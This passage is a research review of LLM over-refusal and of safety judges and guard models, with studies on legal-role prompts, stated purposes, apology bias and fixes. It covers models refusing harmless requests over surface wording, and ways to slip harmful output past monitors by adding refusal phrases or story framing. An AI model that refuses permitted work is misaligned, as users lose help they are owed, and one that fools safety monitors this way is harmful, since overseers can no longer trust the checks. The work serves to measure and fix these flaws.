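Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on a larger scale in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They tested four open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which a court might run on its own computers to keep case files private. They took 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, on subjects such as violence and illegal acts, and began each with a sentence identifying the user as a defence lawyer or an employee of a national supreme court.

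Three of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, refused the lawyer's version of the requests more often, even though its likely purpose is less worrying. Refusals rose by a factor of between 2 and 20, depending on the model and subject. For Gemma and Apertus, politely mentioning a legal role caused more refusals than openly trying to cancel the model's restrictions. The exception, Qwen 3 8B, refused 21 of the 1,000 requests without any added sentence, and claiming a legal role did not significantly change that number.

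Kucherenko and colleagues then asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. With the supreme court sentence added, Llama's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English and from 12.5% to 23.4% in French, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Apertus's refusal rate changed mostly in French, where it rose from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the sentence.

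Kucherenko and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. One plausible cause is a shortcut learned in training. Unverifiable claims of authority are common in attempts to get past safeguards, so a model trained on such attempts might come to treat the claim itself as suspicious. The differences between languages also fit a learned association better than a considered judgment about lawyers. But nobody has examined the training data, and a model might also read the legal role as a sign that the request is about real crimes.

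### Saying what the request is for

Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, varied the stated purpose of a request and found some of the largest changes in refusal reported so far. Each request gave the model a claim, such as "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup", and asked it to reply with a bad argument that changed the subject to someone else's wrongdoing, attacked the person who made the claim or raised something irrelevant. Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 templates and collected 23,990 answers from four models. The table shows the percentage refused under four of the seven framings.

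| Stated purpose | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Manipulation | 66.2 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Teaching | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The subject of the claim mattered far less. Refusal rates, averaged over models and templates, ranged from 19% for the least refused claim to 30% for the most refused. Kanke concludes that refusal depends on surface features of the request rather than the claim's content.

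A stated intention to manipulate people is part of a request's meaning, so a safeguard that judges stance should respond to it. It's also unclear why the claim should matter much, since an irrelevant reply about the World Cup is misleading in the same way as one about the Electoral College. The answers also changed with the stated purpose. When that purpose was teaching, between 89% and 99% of each model's answers named the fallacy they contained, as a teacher would. GPT-5.5's swing from 0% to 100% could be nearly ideal behaviour under a rule that judges stance, but it is harder to defend under one that judges content, because a user can delete the label naming the fallacy and keep the argument.

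The evidence of surface triggers is better where Kanke asked for a deflection without naming a fallacy or stating a purpose. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell to 2.0%, as expected if the fallacy names had been triggering refusals, but Claude's rose to 67.5%, which a word trigger doesn't explain. The comparison is imperfect because the requests for a personal attack also named a fictional opponent, and both models refused those requests much more often than the others.

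DeepSeek and Grok were the stable models here, again because they refused almost nothing. Two LLM judges labeled the answers and agreed on refusal 99% of the time, but Kanke did not check their labels against human ones.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

Users most often notice that a safeguard handles wording poorly when it refuses a harmless request. XSTest, an earlier test by Röttger and others, measured this with 250 harmless requests in ten categories. Weidener and colleagues summarise XSTest as showing that models refused plainly safe requests that superficially resembled unsafe ones. Kucherenko and colleagues credit it with identifying lexical overfitting, the use of particular words as a shortcut, as a main cause.

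The same thing happens in filters on requests. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) examined a selection of the errors their small guard, with 0.3 billion parameters, made on five sets of prompts. The guard flagged harmless prompts that used words such as "punish" and "charge", some of them figuratively. It also flagged neutral questions on sensitive subjects, which the researchers attributed to the model confusing mention of a subject with approval of harm. Some of these prompts were fragments of conversations, such as "Like a gun?", which a person couldn't classify with confidence either.

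A guard's performance can depend heavily on one word in a prompt. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard that labels a prompt and marks the words that make it unsafe. In one experiment, hiding the word the guard had marked with most confidence lowered its F1, a score out of 100 that drops with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, from 87.8 to 66.1 on one set of prompts. Hiding three words lowered it to 37.8. A version trained and tested on a different set fell less, from 88.0 to 83.9 with one word hidden and to 77.7 with three.

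These drops show that the marked words matter, but they don't prove that the guard uses them as a shortcut. Hiding "kill" in "How do I kill my neighbour?" removes the harmful part of the question, so a guard that understood the whole sentence would change its verdict too. Islam and Surdeanu also report that their guard coped well with harmless prompts containing alarming vocabulary. To separate the two explanations, a test has to keep the word and change how it is used. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training pairs based on this principle, which share a topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent, although changing the intent is a broader change than adding a "not".

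The test sets contain errors that bear on negation. Zaratiana and colleagues' sample includes a question about how to avoid accidentally becoming involved in illegal gambling, and the benchmark labels this prompt "unsafe". GLiGuard sensibly allowed it, which lowered its score. "Avoid" functions as a negation here, and the label makes sense only if the annotator overlooked it. A guard trained on many labels like this one would learn to overlook the word too, even if it were capable of interpreting it correctly.

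### Fiction and hypothetical requests

GLiGuard's misses followed a different pattern. Some of the harmful prompts it passed placed the request inside a long story or gave the model a character to play. Zaratiana and colleagues suggest that the story's length and detail diluted the signs of harm. They give examples but no counts, and they did not compare the same request with and without its story, so the explanation remains a guess. Other missed prompts had no story and avoided explicit words.

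Fiction is particularly hard for filters that screen requests, because they can only estimate from the prompt how much harmful detail the story will contain. Lee and Kondor's judge, by contrast, could check the finished story.

One option is to treat the framing itself as a warning sign. GLiGuard can sort prompts into 11 strategies for evading safeguards, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios. When Zaratiana and colleagues had it flag every prompt where it detected one, its F1 rose from 95.8 to 98.5 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but fell from 73.0 to 70.3 on an OpenAI set with more borderline prompts. The average gain over five sets was 0.2 points, and they left the rule out of the version they recommend. These figures cover all 11 strategies together, so the effect of flagging hypothetical wording alone is unknown, though the wrongly flagged prompts would come mainly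 from novelists, teachers and people who like to think in examples.

### What a test of negation would need

Published attack reports, some of which Kanke reviews, have found that past models refused harmful requests less often when the requests were reworded. These reports rarely isolate the effect of negation. They are meant to test whether an attack works, so they tend to change the speaker, purpose, tone and length together, and a success can't be credited to any one of these changes.

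A proper test would also be harder to design than the one on moral dilemmas. Elkins and Chun knew in advance what a coherent pair of answers looked like, but the right response to a negated request depends on what the "not" applies to. A user who writes "Don't tell me how to open the shed" is asking the chatbot to withhold something, so explaining the lock would be a clear mistake. A user who writes "Tell me how not to damage the lock" is still asking for information, and the chatbot should probably give it. The researcher would therefore have to grade what each answer disclosed, under a rule chosen in advance, as well as count refusals.

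The test would also need a control, in which an equally small edit leaves the meaning unchanged. In the legal study, adding one sentence that made the request more respectable raised Llama's refusals on the English court documents by 50 percentage points. If a model is that sensitive to context, a change in refusals after someone adds a "not" may have little to do with negation.

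## Do apologies and refusal phrases mislead output monitors?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a club's shed. The chatbot apologises, declines to help, and then mentions that the key is under the blue pot. An output monitor that applies a content rule should flag this response.

An output monitor might pass a harmful response that contains an apology or refusal phrase. Chatbots that apologise and decline usually stop there, so in most collections of chatbot responses nearly everything that sounds like a refusal is safe. A monitor trained on such a collection could learn to treat refusal language as proof of safety, and it would score well while giving little weight to the rest of the response. It would fail on responses that include a refusal but still provide what was asked for, and a test set with few of those would not expose the problem.

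### An apology as the only difference

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, looked for this error in 11 general language models acting as judges. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material. Various models answered the prompts, and the researchers grouped the answers into 2,303 pairs. A judge read a pair and said which answer was safer, or called a tie.

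In one test, the researchers paired each response with a copy of itself that also contained an apology. The copy kept everything in the original, so they counted a tie as the right answer. If *W* is the percentage of pairs in which the judge called the apologetic copy safer, and *L* the percentage in which it called the original safer, then

bias = *W* − *L*

A judge that always calls a tie scores 0, and so does one that picks each version equally often.

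The other test was closer to how developers use judges. The judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers calculated how often each model won. They then added apologies to all of one model's responses and measured how much its win rate changed. They did the same for the other model and averaged the two changes. In both tests, they showed the judge each pair in both orders, because judges often favour a response because of its position.

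| Judge | Bias on near-identical pairs | Change in win rate when comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

A bias of 97 means GPT-4 Turbo rated the apologetic copy safer at least 97% of the time. When the researchers instead added a fake citation or a closing offer of help, or reworded the response at greater length, GPT-4 Turbo leaned against the altered version by 10 to 25 points, so extra text alone does not explain its preference for the apologetic copy.

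If safety is judged only by content, a tie is the right answer, but a person who had to choose the safer of two harmful texts might also pick the one that expressed some reluctance. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant report no human verdicts on the altered pairs, so some of the bias may come from how the judges interpreted "safer".

### Why 97 points became 15

An apology needs very little weight to decide between two otherwise identical responses. For example, a judge might in effect score safety out of 100, add 5 points for an apology, and call a tie only when two scores are within 2 points of each other. It would score a response at 40 and its apologetic copy at 45, and so pick the copy. It would do the same for every such pair, which gives a bias of 100.

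If the same judge scores one model's response 40 and another's 80, an apology that raises the 40 to 45 doesn't change the verdict. An apology can change the outcome only when the scores were already close and the apologising model wasn't already winning. The near-identical pairs therefore show how consistently a judge favours apologies, and the model comparisons show how often that preference changes the verdict when the responses also differ in other ways.

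A 15-point shift is still large enough to change which model is judged safer. A model that won 45% of its comparisons would win 60% after learning to apologise, without becoming any safer. Random variation is too small to explain the shift. When the researchers reran GPT-4 Turbo on unchanged pairs, 5.7% of its verdicts changed, but the win rates moved by only half a point. The order of the responses could have a larger effect than an apology, and moved Claude 3 Haiku's win rates by 29 points.

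### The judges that did not follow the pattern

Command R Plus rated nearly all the near-identical pairs as ties, and apologies moved its win rates by only a point. Command R, Cohere's smaller model, clearly marked down the apology. It may have learned to penalise apologies, but it also marked down the fake citation by almost exactly as much (48 points and 8 points). Perhaps it penalised irrelevant additions, although the closing offer of help barely affected its verdicts. Both researchers worked at Cohere, which also made the most resistant judge.

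Checking a judge against people would not necessarily have revealed its sensitivity to apologies and similar additions. The 11 judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of the original pairs, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher agreement were not reliably more resistant to these additions. If most of the safe responses in a test contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by favouring apologies. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was less sensitive than most single judges but still favoured apologies.

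### What is known about newer judges

The newest of these judges dates from July 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the apology test on the general models of 2026. Studies of other surface features suggest that stronger judges are harder to sway but not immune. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases, including those towards length and claims of authority, but did not test apologies. On its overall scale, where a higher score means the judge is easier to sway, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges comparing two responses for safety still favoured whichever came first.

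Clear instructions may help more than a newer model. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used a judge with an explicit rule that usable harmful help is still unsafe when it comes with warnings or disclaimers. One of the researchers labeled 624 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, which matched the labels in 98.6% of cases. The judge missed 3 of the 366 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe ones. The result is encouraging, but it combines all kinds of response, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge was on responses that included both a refusal and help.

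Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, give a reason for caution about relying on instructions. They tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and altered the safety policy the judges were given, for example to permit sexual content or to forbid even neutral information on a sensitive subject. The judges mostly applied their default standard of safety instead of the altered policy. Instructions had more effect where the judges had no default to override, and explaining slang and events more recent than their training raised their average F1 by 6 points out of 100.

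The two results are compatible. A rule that a disclaimer doesn't excuse harmful help is probably easy for most judges to follow because it matches what they learned in training. An operator with a more unusual policy, such as a content rule that covers neutral mentions, has less reason to expect the judge to follow it.

Evaluators can also check whether a response that contains a refusal phrase actually refuses. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific risks, uses a judge model to review responses that contain a known refusal phrase, and counts them as refusals only if they provide no substantive content.

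### How a guard could learn the association

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guard models, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. Both record whether each response is a refusal and whether it is harmful. The table covers responses to harmful prompts.

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labeled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
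| Refuses, labeled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labeled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labeled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals are labeled "unharmful". Without assessing the content, a guard that called every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would match the label on (10,651 + 8,341) / 21,286 = 89% of these responses. In GR-Train it would match 93%. Because training rewards a guard for matching labels, it strongly favors learning this rule and only weakly favors learning anything better.

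The imbalance arises because developers often take safe responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it. Even if every label is correct, a monitor trained on such a collection can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety, because the collection lacks examples of text that contains a refusal and is still harmful.

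However, the zero in the audit doesn't prove that refusal wording never appeared in harmful text. The refusal label applies to the whole response, so an annotator might label a response that apologises and then helps as compliance. Some of the 8,341 harmful responses could therefore contain an apology.

The guards' behaviour is better evidence that they learned the association. Feng and colleagues found that adding refusal language to a harmful response can lead guard models to pass it when they would otherwise flag it. Neutral sentences had far less effect on the guards trained on these two collections, so extra text alone does not explain the result. Refusal language had barely more effect than neutral sentences on two guards trained on more varied safe responses, including explanations of the danger and offers of other help. This fits the training-data explanation, though the guards also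 differed in other ways.

Some of the guards also give a separate verdict on whether the chatbot refused. When refusal language misled these guards, often only their verdict on harm changed, so such language can evidently make a guard rate a response as less harmful without making it classify the response as a refusal.

### The same meaning in other words

A guard that relies on familiar wording should also be sensitive to paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this in six open guard models in *Guarding the Meaning*. They had a small language model answer prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, and then reword each answer several times. The guards scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. A response counted as flipped if at least one rewording scored on the other side of the threshold.

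Depending on the guard, the label flipped for 59% to 80% of responses first labeled unsafe and for 0.5% to 4.3% of those first labeled safe.

The high rates seem to be based on few cases. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the number of responses in each group, but the six percentages match 13/22, 19/32, 7/11, 29/43, 31/39 and 47/59 to two decimal places. Only about one in ten two-decimal percentages matches a fraction with a denominator under 60, so all six are very unlikely to do so by chance. The real counts could be multiples of these, such as 14 out of 22 instead of 7 out of 11, but each guard probably labeled only a few dozen responses unsafe, or perhaps a hundred or so.

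The safe group was much larger. One guard flipped on 0.06% of the responses it scored as confidently safe, so there must have been more than 1,500 of them. If the same guard labeled 59 responses unsafe, fewer than 5% of all its verdicts flipped. Pinneri and Louizos report an average flip rate of 36% across the guards, but this average gives equal weight to the responses scored unsafe, ambiguous and safe, even though the groups differ in size.

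Some of the flips may also have been correct. The model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the original meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human ratings confirmed only 64% of the matches it accepted at its basic setting, though stricter settings did better. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people in, so a different verdict could be reasonable. The difference is harder to justify in another example, where a demand to keep mentally disabled people away from society scored 0.26 and a politer version that recommended separating them for their own protection scored 0.87.

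Pinneri and Louizos also wrote refusals by hand, some plain and some whimsical, and scored them as replies to many prompts. These refusals disclose nothing, so flagging any of them is a false positive. On the guard they describe in detail, every refusal had an average safety score above 0.95, but most fell to nearly zero on at least one prompt. One of these was a stock refusal, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the drops. The guard also reads the user's prompt, so perhaps a sufficiently alarming prompt lowered the score of a harmless reply.

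### Stories and unfamiliar sources

Style can have a similar effect when the text contains no refusal. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote 100 responses, half of them harmful, as stories, news reports or bulleted lists. A person who labeled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of them. Of the four safety judges in the study, the one that changed most missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. Its false positives fell from 11 to 7, so the story form made it more likely to answer "safe" whether or not a response was harmful. Two other judges also became more likely to answer "safe", and the fourth became slightly less likely to. With bulleted lists, all four judged one or two more of the 100 responses correctly.

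A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text and what the text is about. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing. Even when the harmful requests were undisguised, the same judge was right on 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's.

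These accuracy figures are for difficult cases, not ordinary use. People labeled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the easy cases in which a chatbot plainly refuses and the judge passes the response.

The sample does contain evidence against the idea that judges always trust a refusal. The most common human rating was the lowest, which the researchers defined as an explicit refusal, yet the automatic judge had flagged every one of those responses. (The researchers collected some of the responses through thousands of attempts at a single request, so even a rare error would turn up often.)

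### Noticing a refusal and trusting it too much

The errors that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant and Feng and colleagues found came mostly from giving refusal wording too much weight, not from missing the negation. A monitor that missed the "not" in a refusal would process it as an offer to help, so adding the refusal should not make a harmful response look safer. Yet most of the judges, and the guards that refusal language misled, treated harmful responses as safer when they included a refusal.

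This doesn't show that monitors parse the negation in refusals. A monitor can learn a stock refusal as a single familiar unit, and many apologies contain no negation. The results are evidence of a shortcut, like those inside general models, but they are little evidence of how well a monitor handles "not" elsewhere. A monitor that understood negation perfectly could still make this mistake. To detect it, a tester has to keep the harmful content fixed and vary only the refusal language, which polarity pairs don't do.

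How much harm gets through depends on how often chatbots produce such mixtures. Let *r* be the share of harmful responses that contain refusal language, and *m* the share of those that the monitor passes only because of it. Then

additional share of harmful responses missed = *r* × *m*

In GR-Train, 114 of the 20,605 harmful responses count as refusals, so *r* is about 0.6%. At that rate, even a monitor that was misled every time would miss only another 0.6% of harmful responses. But GR-Train consists mostly of clear refusals and clear compliance, and some responses that mix the two may not be labeled as such. If a cautious chatbot included refusal language in 20% of its harmful responses and the monitor wrongly passed a quarter of those, the monitor would miss another 5% of harmful responses. The share could be higher if users tried to get such responses.

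## Can training, reasoning or scale repair the weakness?

Researchers have tried strengthening the effect of "not" inside a model, changing the examples a guard learns from, switching off the parts of a guard that carry a shortcut, and explaining a distinction in the prompt. Each repair improved the scores it targeted. But misreading "not" and trusting an apology are separate failures, so a repair for one may not help with the other.

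### Making the "not" count for more

In many of the failures that Yoon and colleagues examined, the model registered the negation but corrected its answer too weakly. They therefore trained a model to correct more strongly, especially when it was confident in its original answer. They call the method Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT).

ALiT starts from the logits that the original model gives for the first token of the answer, and exaggerates the change that the "not" caused:

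target logits = plain logits + *β* × (negated logits − plain logits)

With *β* = 1, the target matches the model's existing behavior. ALiT uses the smallest *β* at which another token leads the original answer by a fixed fraction of the lead that answer had on the plain question.

Suppose the plain question gives "Madrid" a score of 12 and "Paris" a score of 6, and adding "not" changes these to 9 and 7, so the model still says "Madrid". If the fraction is a third, "Paris" must finish 2 ahead, because "Madrid" originally led by 6. Setting *β* = 2 doubles the changes caused by "not", so "Madrid" falls to 12 − 6 = 6 and "Paris" rises to 6 + 2 = 8. If "Madrid" had started at 15 and "not" had caused the same changes, "Paris" would have to finish 3 ahead, which needs *β* = 3. Training moves the model's answers to negated questions towards these targets and penalises changes to its answers to plain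 questions.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B-IT on PopQA questions and tested it on their other five benchmarks. They compared ALiT with three standard methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on chosen answers; unlikelihood training, which makes the original answer less likely; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one answer to another.

| Training | Answer changed | Category kept | Answer diversity | General ability |
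|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

DPO nearly always changed the answer, but almost half the new answers were not the kind of thing the question asked for. Supervised fine-tuning looks as good as ALiT except on diversity, which is 100% minus the share of the most common answer in each category. The fine-tuned model had mostly learned to give a stock alternative, which is wrong whenever the question rules it out. When the original answer was also the model's usual answer to negated questions, fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%.

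For ALiT, the same breakdown gives 40.2% where the two answers matched and 67.1% where they didn't. Both figures are below the overall 85.0%, which is impossible if all three cover the same questions, so relying on them would be unwise.

ALiT's main result is still impressive for such a small loss of general ability. But the target only requires some other token to score highest, and the test only checks whether the model names something else. It is unknown whether ALiT would help a monitor judge negated text that somebody else wrote.

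### Practising on reversed sentences

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used training closer to a reading task. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on pairs of neighbouring sentences from Wikipedia. In one exercise, the model was given the first sentence and had to predict whether the next would contain a negation. In the other, it was given both sentences and had to classify whether the second followed the first. The false examples reversed the polarity of the second sentence, so "The shop was dark. It wasn't open" might become "The shop was dark. It was open."

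This needs no human labels. A program added or removed "not", "n't" or "never", and did so correctly in 96 of the 100 cases the researchers checked.

After further training on CondaQA's examples, models already trained on one of these exercises scored 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points higher on CondaQA than those that weren't. The share of questions that RoBERTa-base answered correctly for every version of a passage rose from 2.4% to as much as 17.6%. BERT-base stayed at around 3%, so its higher accuracy didn't mean it handled negation more reliably. Training on both exercises rarely helped more than training on one.

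The exercises did little harm to accuracy on ordinary inference questions, which mostly stayed within two points of its earlier level. But RoBERTa-large, the strongest of the four models, gained at most half a point on two of three sets of negated inference questions. The exercises may therefore help current models less, since they start out much stronger.

Changing a prompt costs less than training a model. *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) tested prompts that warn the model about negation or give it a persona. These raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17 percentage points over the best competing prompts, and accuracy in one category, distractor negation, by up to 25.14%. The small overall gain suggests that the prompts helped much less in other categories. Reordering a prompt without changing its meaning also made the results unstable, so operators should test the exact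 wording they plan to use.

### Weakening the link between refusal and safety

Guards that trust refusal language need a different repair, such as a change to their training examples. Feng and colleagues found two guards that were hardly more sensitive to refusal language than to neutral sentences. Both were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses that a language model wrote, and not all of them are refusals. On unaltered responses, the two guards had F1 scores of 73 to 74, compared with 76 to 79 for the guards trained on WildGuardMix and GR-Train. These comparisons don't include the same guard trained with and without the extra responses, so they can't show how much the additions helped.

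Adding safe responses that contain no refusal to the training data might help, but it might not be enough. In WildGuardMix, the rule "refusals are unharmful and everything else is harmful" matches 89% of the labels on responses to harmful prompts. Adding 5,200 safe responses without refusals would lower that to 72%. The rule would become less useful, but every refusal would still be labeled "unharmful", so trusting one would never be a mistake in training. To change that, the dataset would also need harmful responses that contain refusal language.

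Feng and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from guards that had already learned it. They collected 300 cases in which refusal language had changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful, along with examples the guard should keep handling as before. They searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons to switch off, requiring the remaining components to reproduce the correct verdicts and the removed ones to reproduce the mistaken verdicts. The search removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard, and left the rest unchanged.

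Across seven guards, the share of harmful responses that at least one refusal phrase could get past the guard fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised 96.9% of real refusals, down from 98.9%, and refusal F1 changed by at most 2.11 points for any guard. This is good evidence that a guard doesn't need the shortcut to recognise a refusal.

The repair also made the guards more likely to flag responses in general. They caught 76.7% of unaltered harmful responses, up from 71.6%, but their average F1 barely changed, so false positives must have increased. The published scores imply that harmless responses made up about 20% of what the guards flagged before the repair and about 26% afterwards. The method also requires access to a guard's internals, which customers of a commercial moderation service don't have.

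### The same words with a different intent

To keep a model from using alarming words as a shortcut, *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs each harmful training prompt with a harmless one that has similar wording but a different intent. For example, "How can I get into the club's shed without anyone noticing?" might be paired with "How would a club notice that someone had got into its shed?" Both contain "shed" and a form of "get into", so the model can't use those words to tell which prompt is harmful.

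The developers, at Astroware AI, wrote policies covering 2,416 kinds of harmful request and required a harmless counterpart for each. Language models then generated about 1.26 million prompts. A harmful prompt and its harmless twin are always placed together in either the training data or the test data, because a guard trained on one could do well on the other just by recognising the topic. Training the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter guard took eight hours on two high-end chips.

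That guard averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, against 87.0 for the best earlier open guard in the comparison. But the new collection took phrasing and difficult examples from the training portions of several of those benchmarks, which probably gave the guard an advantage. The published comparison also has no version trained without the twins, so their effect can't be separated from that of a large and carefully balanced collection.

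The smaller guard's false positive rate averaged 4.3% on the seven benchmarks, but the guard does much worse in some languages other than English. In a breakdown by language, it flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi. The developers attribute the last two figures to thin training coverage. Whatever the cause, the guard can't be judging intent well in those languages.

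HaloGuard reads only prompts, and its twins usually differ by more than a "not". The same method could produce polarity pairs for an output monitor, if the developers first decided which verdict each half should get.

### Where consistency becomes a mistake

Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to score rewordings of a response alike. If the versions of a response have safety scores *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, training reduces their average distance from a shared target *t*:

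loss = (|*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*

When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, the guards became more consistent partly by rating everything safer, and their accuracy fell. They got better results by choosing a lower target when a few versions scored unusually high, a higher one when a few scored unusually low, and otherwise one slightly below the middle. This reduced label flips by an average of 58% across six guards. Accuracy on a separate set of labeled responses rose in five of them, with an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points.

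The method is safe only if the versions mean the same thing. Suppose "Mix these two cleaning products" is mistakenly included as a paraphrase of "Do not mix these two cleaning products", and the guard correctly scores them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss reaches zero only if both sentences get the same score, so training would penalise the correct scores and, in effect, teach the guard to ignore the "not".

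Pinneri and Louizos told the model that filtered their paraphrases to be wary of negations. But human ratings had shown that many of the pairs it accepted at its basic setting didn't closely match in meaning. At a much stricter setting, 92% of the accepted pairs did, but the filter found only 6.5% of the true matches. In one published example of a loose match, the filter accepted "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a rewording of "Don't let anyone in". The rewording scored 0.90 before training and 0.44 afterwards, so the trained guard flags it.

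The edits a guard should ignore also depend on the rule, because a content rule can require the same verdict on both halves of a polarity pair. Training should therefore make scores agree when an edit changes nothing the rule depends on, as with paraphrases, and push them to opposite sides of the threshold when an edit reverses the verdict, as with twins.

### Explaining mention to the model

Gligorić and colleagues corrected errors about use and mention without any training. In their fullest prompt, they defined the distinction, stated that mentioning hateful or false language doesn't make a text hateful or false, gave worked examples and told the model to think step by step.

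| GPT-4's verdicts | Usual prompt | Fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to hate wrongly flagged | 8.89% | 1.55% |
| Hateful statements caught | 80.00% | 77.61% |
| Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | 10.21% | 4.18% |
| Misinformation caught | 91.98% | 89.57% |

Wrongly flagged counterspeech fell by 83% for hate and 59% for misinformation, while the number of harmful statements caught fell by about 3% for both. Whether this is a good trade depends on the mix of posts. With 1,000 replies to hate and 1,000 hateful statements, the prompt would prevent about 73 replies from being wrongly flagged and miss about 24 more hateful statements. If hateful statements outnumbered the replies by more than three to one, the prompt would add more errors than it removed. A platform might reasonably consider one kind of error worse than the other, though.

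For hate, the examples alone reduced wrongly flagged replies to 5.02%, and the definition and instruction alone to 5.41%. Gligorić and colleagues didn't test step-by-step thinking by itself, so it's unclear how much of the remaining improvement came from it. They also didn't test hateful posts written to look like counterspeech, which a more tolerant prompt might let through.

### Refusing by giving a reason

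False refusals may come partly from the stock sentence that opens many refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* separates that sentence from the explanation that follows it. The researchers trained four base models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the responses to the harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B. The harmless requests are XSTest prompts that look harmful, and the last column covers two sets of harmful requests.

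| Training responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason, then refusal sentence | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% and 5% |

A stock refusal is the same whatever the user asked, so the model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains an alarming word. To write a reason for refusing, the model has to identify what is wrong with the particular request. Such a reason is hard to find for a question about blowing up a balloon, and the model trained only on reasons explained how to inflate the balloon.

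The downside was a small rise in harmful compliance. On one of the two sets, it rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B. On four sets of harder or disguised requests, both models did about as well with reasons alone as with reasons plus the refusal sentence.

### What was new in the tests

Most of these repairs faced some test outside their training data, but each test also kept something familiar.

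| Repair | What was new | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| ALiT | Questions from five other benchmarks, including some about pictures | The task and the four ways of adding a negation |
| Reversed sentences | Over 200 negating words and phrases, after practice with three | The models usually trained on the benchmark's own examples as well |
| Component suppression | Two other datasets, and refusal language elsewhere in the response | The refusal phrases |
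| Harmless twins | A separate test in 17 languages | Many test prompts came from WildGuardMix, which had also supplied training material |
| Consistent paraphrases | Four new styles, including legal language and pirate talk | A language model wrote the rewordings |
| Reasons without refusals | Requests from other collections | The requests were mostly short |
| Prompts about mention | Nothing obvious | The two topics, hate and misinformation |

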